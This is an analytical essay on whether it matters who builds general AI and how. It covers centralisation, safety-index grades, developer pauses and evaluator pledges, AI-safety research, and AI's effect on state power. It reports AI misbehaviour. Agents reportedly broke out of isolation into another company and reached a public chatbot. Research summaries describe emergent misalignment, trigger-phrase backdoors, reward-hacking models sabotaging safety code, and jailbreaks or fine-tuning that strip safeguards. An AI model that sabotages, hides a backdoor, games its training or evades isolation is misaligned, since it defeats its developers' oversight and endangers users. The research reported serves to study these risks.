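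Forethought concludes that a single project to build general AI would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but says this is very uncertain. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it would be under less pressure to let the public use its best systems. Companies share their technology partly because they would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly could promise to sell access and accept oversight, then break that promise without losing any customers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes written plans for responding to an attempted power grab from within, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them. Such plans help only if someone can still enforce them once the project is very powerful.

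One compromise would allow only one organisation to carry out the huge first stage of training, and ban it from all other business. Competing companies would then adapt its models and sell them. This would end the race to train the largest model and still give customers a choice, but the organisation would remain a tempting target for anyone who wanted control.

In some scenarios, how far ahead the leading project is matters more than how many projects there are. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether AI progress could be so fast that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. It also considers the possibility that competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. Who builds AGI first matters less if competitors catch up within months.

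### The mark a developer leaves on a model

Developers can influence a model's answers by choosing its training data, rewarding some answers over others, and writing its standing instructions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked popular models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then measured how favourable each description was. The descriptions differed with the region where the developer was based. They also differed when the same model answered in another language, so the developer was not the only influence.

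Chinese and American models differ more sharply in how often they refuse to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them and Baidu's about 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow official rules on content, so these refusals may reflect government policy more than the companies' own choices.

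The pattern reverses for dangerous requests. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked models for help with plainly malicious tasks, using a common trick to get around their safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agency belongs to a rival government, but the test method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

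Political differences between models from the same country don't always match what their developers wanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants saw the strongest left-wing slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's xAI, which had promised an alternative to left-leaning chatbots.

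More direct intervention has more obvious effects. In July 2025 Willison asked xAI's Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and watched it search for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

There is also evidence that models from different developers resemble one another. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests and found that most leaned left. But Rozado also shifted a model's politics with a modest amount of extra training, so the resemblance isn't inevitable. Such tests are a crude measure, because models often answer differently when they can use their own words. All these studies used models that developers have since replaced, and they measured the models' answers rather than the effects on readers.

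### How differently developers treat safety

The latest independent comparison of safety practices is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | B | D+ |
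| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 (C) | C− | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Companies under the same government can differ widely. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart, while the three Chinese companies are within half a point of one another. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most of the world. A developer's own choices therefore seem to matter a good deal, at least where the law leaves room for them.

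The index measures published policies and practices, which may be a poor guide to actual harm. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, so some of their lead may come from willingness to answer questions. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. According to NDTV, Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models.

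The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people, was a D+. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". Careful and careless companies differ much less on this danger, which is the one that worries some researchers most.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

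Some researchers argue that it would not matter whether a superintelligence's developer was kind or cruel, because neither could choose what the system wanted. Nobody writes an AI system's goals. Training only selects for good behaviour, which many different goals could produce. These researchers compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. In the researchers' view, a superintelligence might similarly end up wanting something that only resembled its makers' wishes, and it would then have little reason to keep people alive and people could not stop it.

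The Hugging Face attack supports part of this, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. But those agents were pursuing a goal related to their test, and people did stop them. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, thinks evolution is a poor comparison because developers can examine a system, find where it goes wrong and retrain it. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that the argument relies on a sudden jump in ability, which would leave no time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to one that can, and that a capable system could behave well until its makers trusted it.

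The difficulty of controlling general AI is not enough to support the objection. If a careful developer had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one had a 60% chance, it would matter a great deal who built it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the risk to be close to 100% for both, however much time and effort the careful developer spends. The poor grades for existential safety show that no company has a convincing plan, but they don't show that none could find one.

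Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, builders could differ in whether they go ahead with it. The two writers themselves call for an international ban, which would work only if governments and companies can choose to stop. Who builds the less powerful systems that come first would also matter for jobs and the balance of power, whatever the eventual outcome.

### Does competition make builders alike?

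Another objection is that developers start with different aims, but competition gradually removes the differences. A company that spends longer on safety loses customers, staff and investment to those that don't, so it must copy them or fall behind.

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether the builder matters, because former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its main purpose. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not include that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened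 or dropped their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

A serious argument supports the new policy. Suppose a careful company needs four months to make its next model safe. If it leads its nearest rival by six months, it can pause and still be two months ahead. If it leads by one month and pauses, the rival reaches the same ability three months before it does, perhaps with a less safe system. A pause might then make the world more dangerous. But every company can use this argument, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that they all stop.

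The case fits the objection well, though one case can't show how much of the change was due to competition. Anthropic's leaders could also have changed their minds about the risks, or found that the old promise was too vague to apply. And companies can move in the same direction but still differ. The index used evidence from after the February change, and Anthropic still scored four times as high as xAI. Anthropic also lost a contract because it refused the Pentagon's terms.

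Defenders of the objection can answer that the Pentagon could use another supplier. By 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were all seeking defence work, so one company's refusal might change the supplier without changing what the military does. To make the objection succeed, its defenders would have to show that companies converge in their effects as well as their policies. For example, AI would have to harm about as many people, and leave them as able to get redress, whether a careful or a careless company led the market.

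Developers now say they want help with the problem. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes smaller steps that companies have taken without such an agreement. Amodei has announced some that Anthropic took alone, and OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. These steps cost far less than holding back a profitable model while a rival releases one.

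Competition can explain how companies behave only while they have competitors. A single western project would have no domestic rival, so it could pause more easily. But if it chose not to pause, its customers would have no other provider to switch to.

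## Does it matter how general AI is built?

A developer could build general AI as one agent or many specialised services, let it act alone or only answer questions, and choose what behaviour training rewards. The developer also decides who gets the finished model and how soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

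The evidence for that view is uneven. Experiments show that small training choices can change a model's behaviour far outside the training task, and that people who can retrain a model can often remove its safeguards. The cases for separate services and for less autonomous systems rest mostly on argument rather than experiments. Nobody has yet measured whether slowing down makes AI safer.

### One agent or many services

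In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an alternative to a single general agent. In this alternative, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, many AI services each do a limited job. Suppose a town wants a bridge. One service proposes designs, another calculates whether each would stand up, a third estimates the costs, and the town's engineers choose a design. Each service stops when it has delivered its result. If the town needs something that no service can do, another service builds and tests a new one. Together, the services could do the same work as a general agent, but none of them would need a goal that lasts beyond its job.

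This structure lets people check the work as it passes from one service to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has ten steps and the service at each step makes a serious mistake 2% of the time. The chance that the project has no serious mistakes is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a separate service catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%.

The improvement is smaller if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the service it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Such overlap is likely in practice because adapting a general model usually costs less than building a new system, so the design and checking services may be the same model with different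 instructions. Each would still have all the model's other abilities.

The main objection to Drexler's plan is that someone or something has to coordinate the services. If people do it, they slow everything down. If a firm automates the coordination and tells the system to get the bridge built, the firm has made an agent out of services. Drexler accepts that people could build agents, but argues that they don't need them to get the work done.

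AlphaFold supports Drexler's view for single tasks, and the researchers who favour adaptable specialists also expect a collection of models to perform better than one. But nobody has run a large organisation on separate services and compared the accidents with those of a general agent. The Hugging Face incident did not test Drexler's plan, because the agents were general. It does show that dividing a system protects people only if its parts stay separate, since OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents from one another.

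### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would limit the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence in any one AI system. He sorts systems by these three properties in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay on AGI, *Keep the Future Human*. Intelligence here means how capable a system is. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at Go.

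Aguirre sees the least danger in systems like these. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and need much more care. He wants nobody to build a system with high levels of all three until they can guarantee control over it, and he calls the remaining systems "Tool AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who profile agents by similar properties, don't rule out any combination.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. One way to get such a guarantee would be to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a large language model. Aguirre calls the plan very ambitious.

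Aguirre's best argument is that waiting is easier to reverse than rushing. If people wait, they can still build general AI later, but if they rush and lose control of it, they may not recover. In the meantime, tools could provide most of the benefits, because biologists with good software can look for cures without a digital biologist to replace them. Aguirre concedes that some cures would come later and that this is a real drawback. Amodei gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

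### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more specific design for a system without autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it "Scientist AI". One part of it proposes theories that could explain the available data. Another part uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain the answers are. The system has no goals of its own in the world and takes no actions.

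It could also act as a guard for an agent built by someone else. Before the agent does something, the guard estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It averages over all the theories it considers plausible:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}_i,\ \text{action})$$

Suppose an agent in a chemical plant is about to open a valve. Under the theory that best fits the data, which has a 90% probability of being correct, the valve leads to an empty tank and the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under the other theory, which has a 10% probability, it leads to a full tank and the chance of harm is 50%. The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. A guard that considered only the more probable theory would put the risk at 0.1% and let the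 agent open the valve.

A real situation has too many possible theories to list, unlike the example with its two, so the system would have to approximate. It would also need a definition of harm that covered cases its makers hadn't thought of. The proposal explains how a Scientist AI could work, but it doesn't include a full-scale system to test. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design.

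### Will people turn tools into agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice would lose to ones that act, because customers would pay more for finished work than for suggestions. He also expected that a system would learn and reason better if it could choose what to read, calculate and try next.

Much of what has happened since fits his argument. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that answered messages. By the end of the month, an independent developer had published Auto-GPT, a program that gave the model a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step and repeated the process. AI developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at choosing their own steps, and they now sell agents of their own.

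But Auto-GPT often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. Agents became useful for long tasks only after developers trained models for such work and built better harnesses. A developer that leaves out this training therefore limits what users can do with its model, at least for a while. This limit doesn't hold if a competitor does the training, or if users can train the model themselves.

Supporters of tools can accept all of this. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit the dangerous combination, so he doesn't rely on companies giving up profitable products. Bengio's guard is meant to work alongside agents. The objection is strongest against a developer that hopes to make the world safer just by selling a tool. Its product may be safer, but its customers can still buy an agent from someone else.

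### When narrow training has broad effects

The strongest experimental evidence that it matters how AI is built comes from an accidental discovery. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for code and the model's reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The exchanges included nothing about politics, ethics or AI.

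The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. Some answers said that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. A second model graded the answers. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the answers were "misaligned", meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer estimate because they hadn't picked those questions to bring out the effect.

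Two comparisons help to explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user had asked for it to teach a class on computer security. Insecure code was helpful to that user, but it betrayed the users in the original examples, who hadn't asked for it. The model seems to have learnt something about what kind of assistant would give such a reply.

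In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, but almost only when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

### Why does it spread?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in such models that was also strong when the model read quotations from villains and other immoral characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Because the researchers changed the pattern directly, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers also reversed most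 of the misalignment.

Pre-training on stories, arguments and forum posts may have given the model many characters it can imitate. Fine-tuning on bad code then makes it more likely to imitate one of the nastier ones, even when it answers questions about other things, such as ruling the world. Useful skills transfer in a similar way, because training on one subject strengthens features that other subjects use.

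Other experiments suggest why the model doesn't learn only to write bad code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky sports advice or reckless financial tips. The models, including some fairly small ones, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In later work, the researchers trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Training produced a general tendency to give harmful advice more easily than one limited to medicine.

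The effect can also appear without deliberately harmful examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used programming exercises from the company's real training. They first gave a model documents about ways to cheat on these exercises, such as making a program quit before the tests could fail. Once the model had learnt to cheat, it began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

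The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the class on computer security, what an action means in context seems to matter more than the action itself. A developer can therefore reduce the broader misbehaviour by changing a sentence in the training instructions, though fixing the exercises so that they don't reward cheating would be better still.

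These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and in the first ones the researchers deliberately trained bad behaviour. Giving a strange answer about ruling the world is also very different from trying to do it. But the effect has appeared in models from several developers and with several kinds of training data. This creates a problem for Drexler's plan, because a service built by fine-tuning a general model may pick up traits that no test of its narrow job would reveal.

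### Open and closed models

After training a model, a developer can keep the parameters on its own computers and sell access to the model, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. Models with published parameters are called open-weight models, because most parameters are also called "weights".

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back. OpenAI says in the safety documentation for its own open models that determined attackers could train a model to stop refusing requests, and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw access. Very little training may be enough. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They retrained this closed model through OpenAI's paid service, so keeping the parameters private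 doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it does let the company inspect what customers train on and close their accounts.

The choice of training data can make an open model harder to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model had no such knowledge for an attacker to uncover, and it resisted learning it from further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biological-threat text. The filtering barely affected its performance on unrelated tests. However, the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since a model that writes good software needs to know a lot about security flaws.

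The best argument for open models is that they spread power among more people. A company can't raise the price of a model that its customers already have, or cut them off from it. Outside researchers can also examine the models' internals, as Turner and colleagues did to study misalignment. Aguirre doubts that openness does much to prevent concentrated power, and points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. His comparison is fair about which products dominate but weaker about access, because anyone who distrusts those companies can still use Linux.

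How much a closed release protects people depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, based on its capabilities index. The lag may be longer for unfamiliar problems. On ARC's games, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol had done in July. However, the harnesses may have differed, and DeepSeek may have a stronger model.

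A developer can also sell a model but restrict its most dangerous abilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This lets some defenders find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. It also makes everyone else's security depend on which testers the company chooses, and the head start lasts only until an open model matches those abilities.

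### The pauses of 2026

Slowing down is useful only if developers use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls current models a gold mine for such research, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Employees had asked for something similar before their companies did. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

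Several companies slowed down for a time after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI also suspended training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions one of the incidents behind this, in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

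By the end of November, OpenAI was describing that pause as a past decision and had released a newer model, GPT-6.2, though it may have trained the model before the pause. OpenAI says the pause was costly and that it couldn't tell whether its competitors were being equally careful.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The delay let it move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs don't show that the next model will have the goals its makers intended, or that the company is slowing down overall. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic, Nathan Calvin, points to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing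 power. Amodei answered him with a list of costly choices, such as delaying the release of Mythos.

### What became of the evaluator pledges

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what the two companies then did:

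| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Offices, company computers and most of the systems its own risk teams use | Selected models, data and staff, for agreed questions |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short pilots, some lasting six weeks or four months, and no access to Slack, the staff's messaging system |
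| Publication | No veto on findings, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Depends on the evaluator: Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. OpenAI's evaluators will study important questions, including whether models secretly work against their developers. But Zvi notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of the pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat.

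Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and excludes those who own shares in the company. That removes one motive for writing a favorable report, but evaluators may still write one because they want to be invited back. METR has promised to publish its results, which will at least let outsiders judge how critical it is willing to be.

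### Speed limits and common thresholds

Amodei's main new proposal is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. METR found in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If each model speeds up work on its successor, models could improve faster than people can check them.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which he says it may lengthen. If a company needed 90 days (an invented figure) to build each model with the help of the last, a 14-day wait would make the cycle at most 16% longer, while a 90-day wait could double it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep working with the older model while they wait.

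OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes it as a series of limits that companies would cross only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

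$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words (real models use tokens). If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16) to the power of −1/2, or 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

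Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is still informative when a model gets full marks on ordinary tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without predicting text any better, and so without crossing a limit based on perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because these come from the company's internal code.

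Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that AI companies shouldn't police themselves, especially when the one calling for a slowdown is ahead. His suspicion is reasonable, since a shared limit on the pace of development could protect the leader from its rivals. The limit could still be a good idea, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. Others want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban AI that people can't control. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states might continue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks him whether he would support a stop that included everybody, and how Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build AI safely.

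## Would general AI make the state stronger or weaker towards its citizens?

General AI could strengthen a state by letting it watch, judge and police its citizens with far fewer officials. It could also weaken the state if companies and private groups adopted it faster than governments did. A government with capable machines could also stop needing its citizens' work, taxes or military service, and so have less reason to serve them. No government has yet replaced most of its taxpayers or soldiers with machines, so the closest evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue. The effects of that revenue seem to depend heavily on how democratic the country was before it had oil money.

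### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong. A strong state can stop gangs, enforce contracts and run schools, while a strong society, with its unions, newspapers, churches and protest movements, can stop the state from abusing that power. Acemoglu and Robinson borrow Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler, Leviathan. A state too weak to keep order is an "absent Leviathan", one that dominates society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that society keeps in check is a "shackled Leviathan".

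They picture a country's history as a path across a graph, with the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side. The corridor runs diagonally and widens towards the top, because freedom is easier to keep once both are strong. The book doesn't plot any countries, so *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used language models to score twelve countries from 0 to 10 for each decade. One model's latest scores put India inside the corridor, with 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state. Lebanon, with 4.8 for society and 1.9 for the state, is well below it. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and moved back towards it after 1990.

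These scores illustrate the idea but don't test it. For most countries, changes in the state power scores barely correlated with changes in an expert index, partly because the index measured only control over territory. The index was probably also in the models' training data.

A country stays in the corridor only while state and society keep pace with each other, and a new technology can help one more than the other. Factories, for example, brought large numbers of workers together, which made strikes and protests easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic governments responded with social insurance and formal bargaining with unions.

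### Out on either side

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that general AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. They define general AI as the "Expert" level in the framework of Morris and colleagues, which is comparable to the top tenth of skilled adults.

General AI could make the state more despotic, mainly by making it cheaper to watch people. Police usually look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, because they don't have enough officers to watch every screen. A model could monitor every camera all the time. Governments could then enforce minor laws they now mostly ignore, including laws that legislators wrote expecting officers to use discretion.

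Tesla's driving software gives an idea of what strict enforcement would be like. It had learnt from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but common. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software. Few people would want the police to treat every human driver that strictly. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, because it would expose outdated laws and put pressure on legislators to change them.

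Private groups could instead become more powerful than the state. Hammond had already imagined this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In his scenario, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts. People who can afford it turn to private judges, private schools and gated towns with their own surveillance. The government survives mostly to manage contracts.

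The scenario is speculation, with dates running past 2040, but Hammond offers one small precedent. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to 10% within five years of the arrival of ride-hailing apps, and control passed from a public commission to companies. New York's commission later licensed the apps' drivers, limited their numbers and set minimum pay, which weakens the precedent because it shows that a government can regain some control of an industry after losing it quickly.

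Both changes can happen in the same country. Electronic payments let tax offices see sales that used to take place in cash, while cryptocurrencies gave some people a new way to hide money. General AI could similarly make ordinary employees' lives easier for the state to see and wealthy investors' lives harder to see, in which case the state would be despotic towards the employees but absent for the investors.

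### One decision: whom to audit

Bullock and colleagues look for these effects at three levels of government, starting with individual decisions. Their main case is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the US tax system to people on low wages. The tax agency audits claimants at a high rate, and Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of the burden. One reason is that the agency's software can open and process these audits automatically. The software follows fixed rules, which work for these simple returns but not for a rich person's return that includes partnerships and trusts.

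This bias comes partly from how narrow the software is. A more general system could read a complicated return and recognise when a small discrepancy has an innocent explanation, such as a child who moved between two households. That would remove the technical reason for concentrating on poor people, but politicians and agency heads could still concentrate on them because rich people hire better lawyers.

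A mistake can also spread further when one system makes every decision. Suppose 500 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year. An official who misreads a rule can wrong at most 1,000 families a year. If a single model decides all 500,000 claims, the same error can affect every family the rule applies to. A manager can retrain or dismiss an official, and a court can sometimes punish one. Since nobody can punish a model, the agency would have to answer for its mistakes.

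Governments have mostly avoided this problem so far by keeping people in charge of difficult decisions. In 2023 the US government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in its departments and agencies. According to Bullock and colleagues, most of these uses produced or simplified data, made predictions or supported a human decision.

### The organisation: who acts on the answer

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers were turning "street-level" bureaucracies, where officials meet people and use their own judgement, into "system-level" ones. There, software makes the decisions, and the remaining staff design it, explain it and handle complaints. Dutch traffic fines were one of their examples. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner from the number plate, and the owner receives a fine without any police officer considering the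 case.

This works for speeding because the rule is simple. General AI could extend it to work that needs judgement, such as deciding whether a family needs a social worker. Bullock and colleagues consider one design in which a single vast system copies itself for each task and shares information among the copies. Another keeps the traditional hierarchy of offices but puts an AI agent in each post. Either way, a few people at the top could change how the entire agency behaved by changing the AI's instructions, without having to persuade thousands of officials. Bullock and colleagues think this much central control is incompatible with a free society unless governments deliberately build in ways for others to take part.

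But a smarter machine doesn't automatically make an organisation more capable. Bullock and colleagues mention a field study in which a tax department tried a model for finding bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear procedure for following up. It lacked state capacity, the ability to carry out decisions, even when the model was right. A general system might eventually do the follow-up work too, but only if the department gave it access and legal authority.

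### The vote: a digital twin

At the third level, the democratic process, the example is still experimental. In 2024, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues built simple "digital twins" of citizens. Each twin used a language model to imitate one person, based on a short list of personal characteristics and that person's choices between pairs of policies. A more detailed twin might one day vote on its owner's behalf on hundreds of questions that the owner has no time to study. Citizens could then tell their government far more than they can with one vote every few years. Elected representatives might spend more time overseeing the system than speaking for voters.

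Bullock and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably accept a twin that was right 99% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose twins vote in a referendum on behalf of a million people, of whom 505,000 are in favour and 495,000 against. If 1% of the twins on each side vote wrongly, the errors almost cancel out, and 504,900 votes are in favour. But twins built on the same model might all make the same kind of mistake. If all 10,000 errors turned a yes into a no, 495,000 votes would be in favour, and the proposal would lose.

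Whoever trained the model could therefore change a close result without tampering with any ballots. The same danger exists on a smaller scale if people cast their own votes but ask one popular chatbot how to vote. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their political choices would stop taking part in a common project. A society that no longer practises arguing and organising would be less able to keep its state in check.

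### Does the state need its citizens?

All three cases assume that the government still has a reason to care what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that general AI could weaken that reason. Citizens influence the state openly, by voting and petitioning, but also because it can't function without their taxes, their service in the army and police, and their work as officials.

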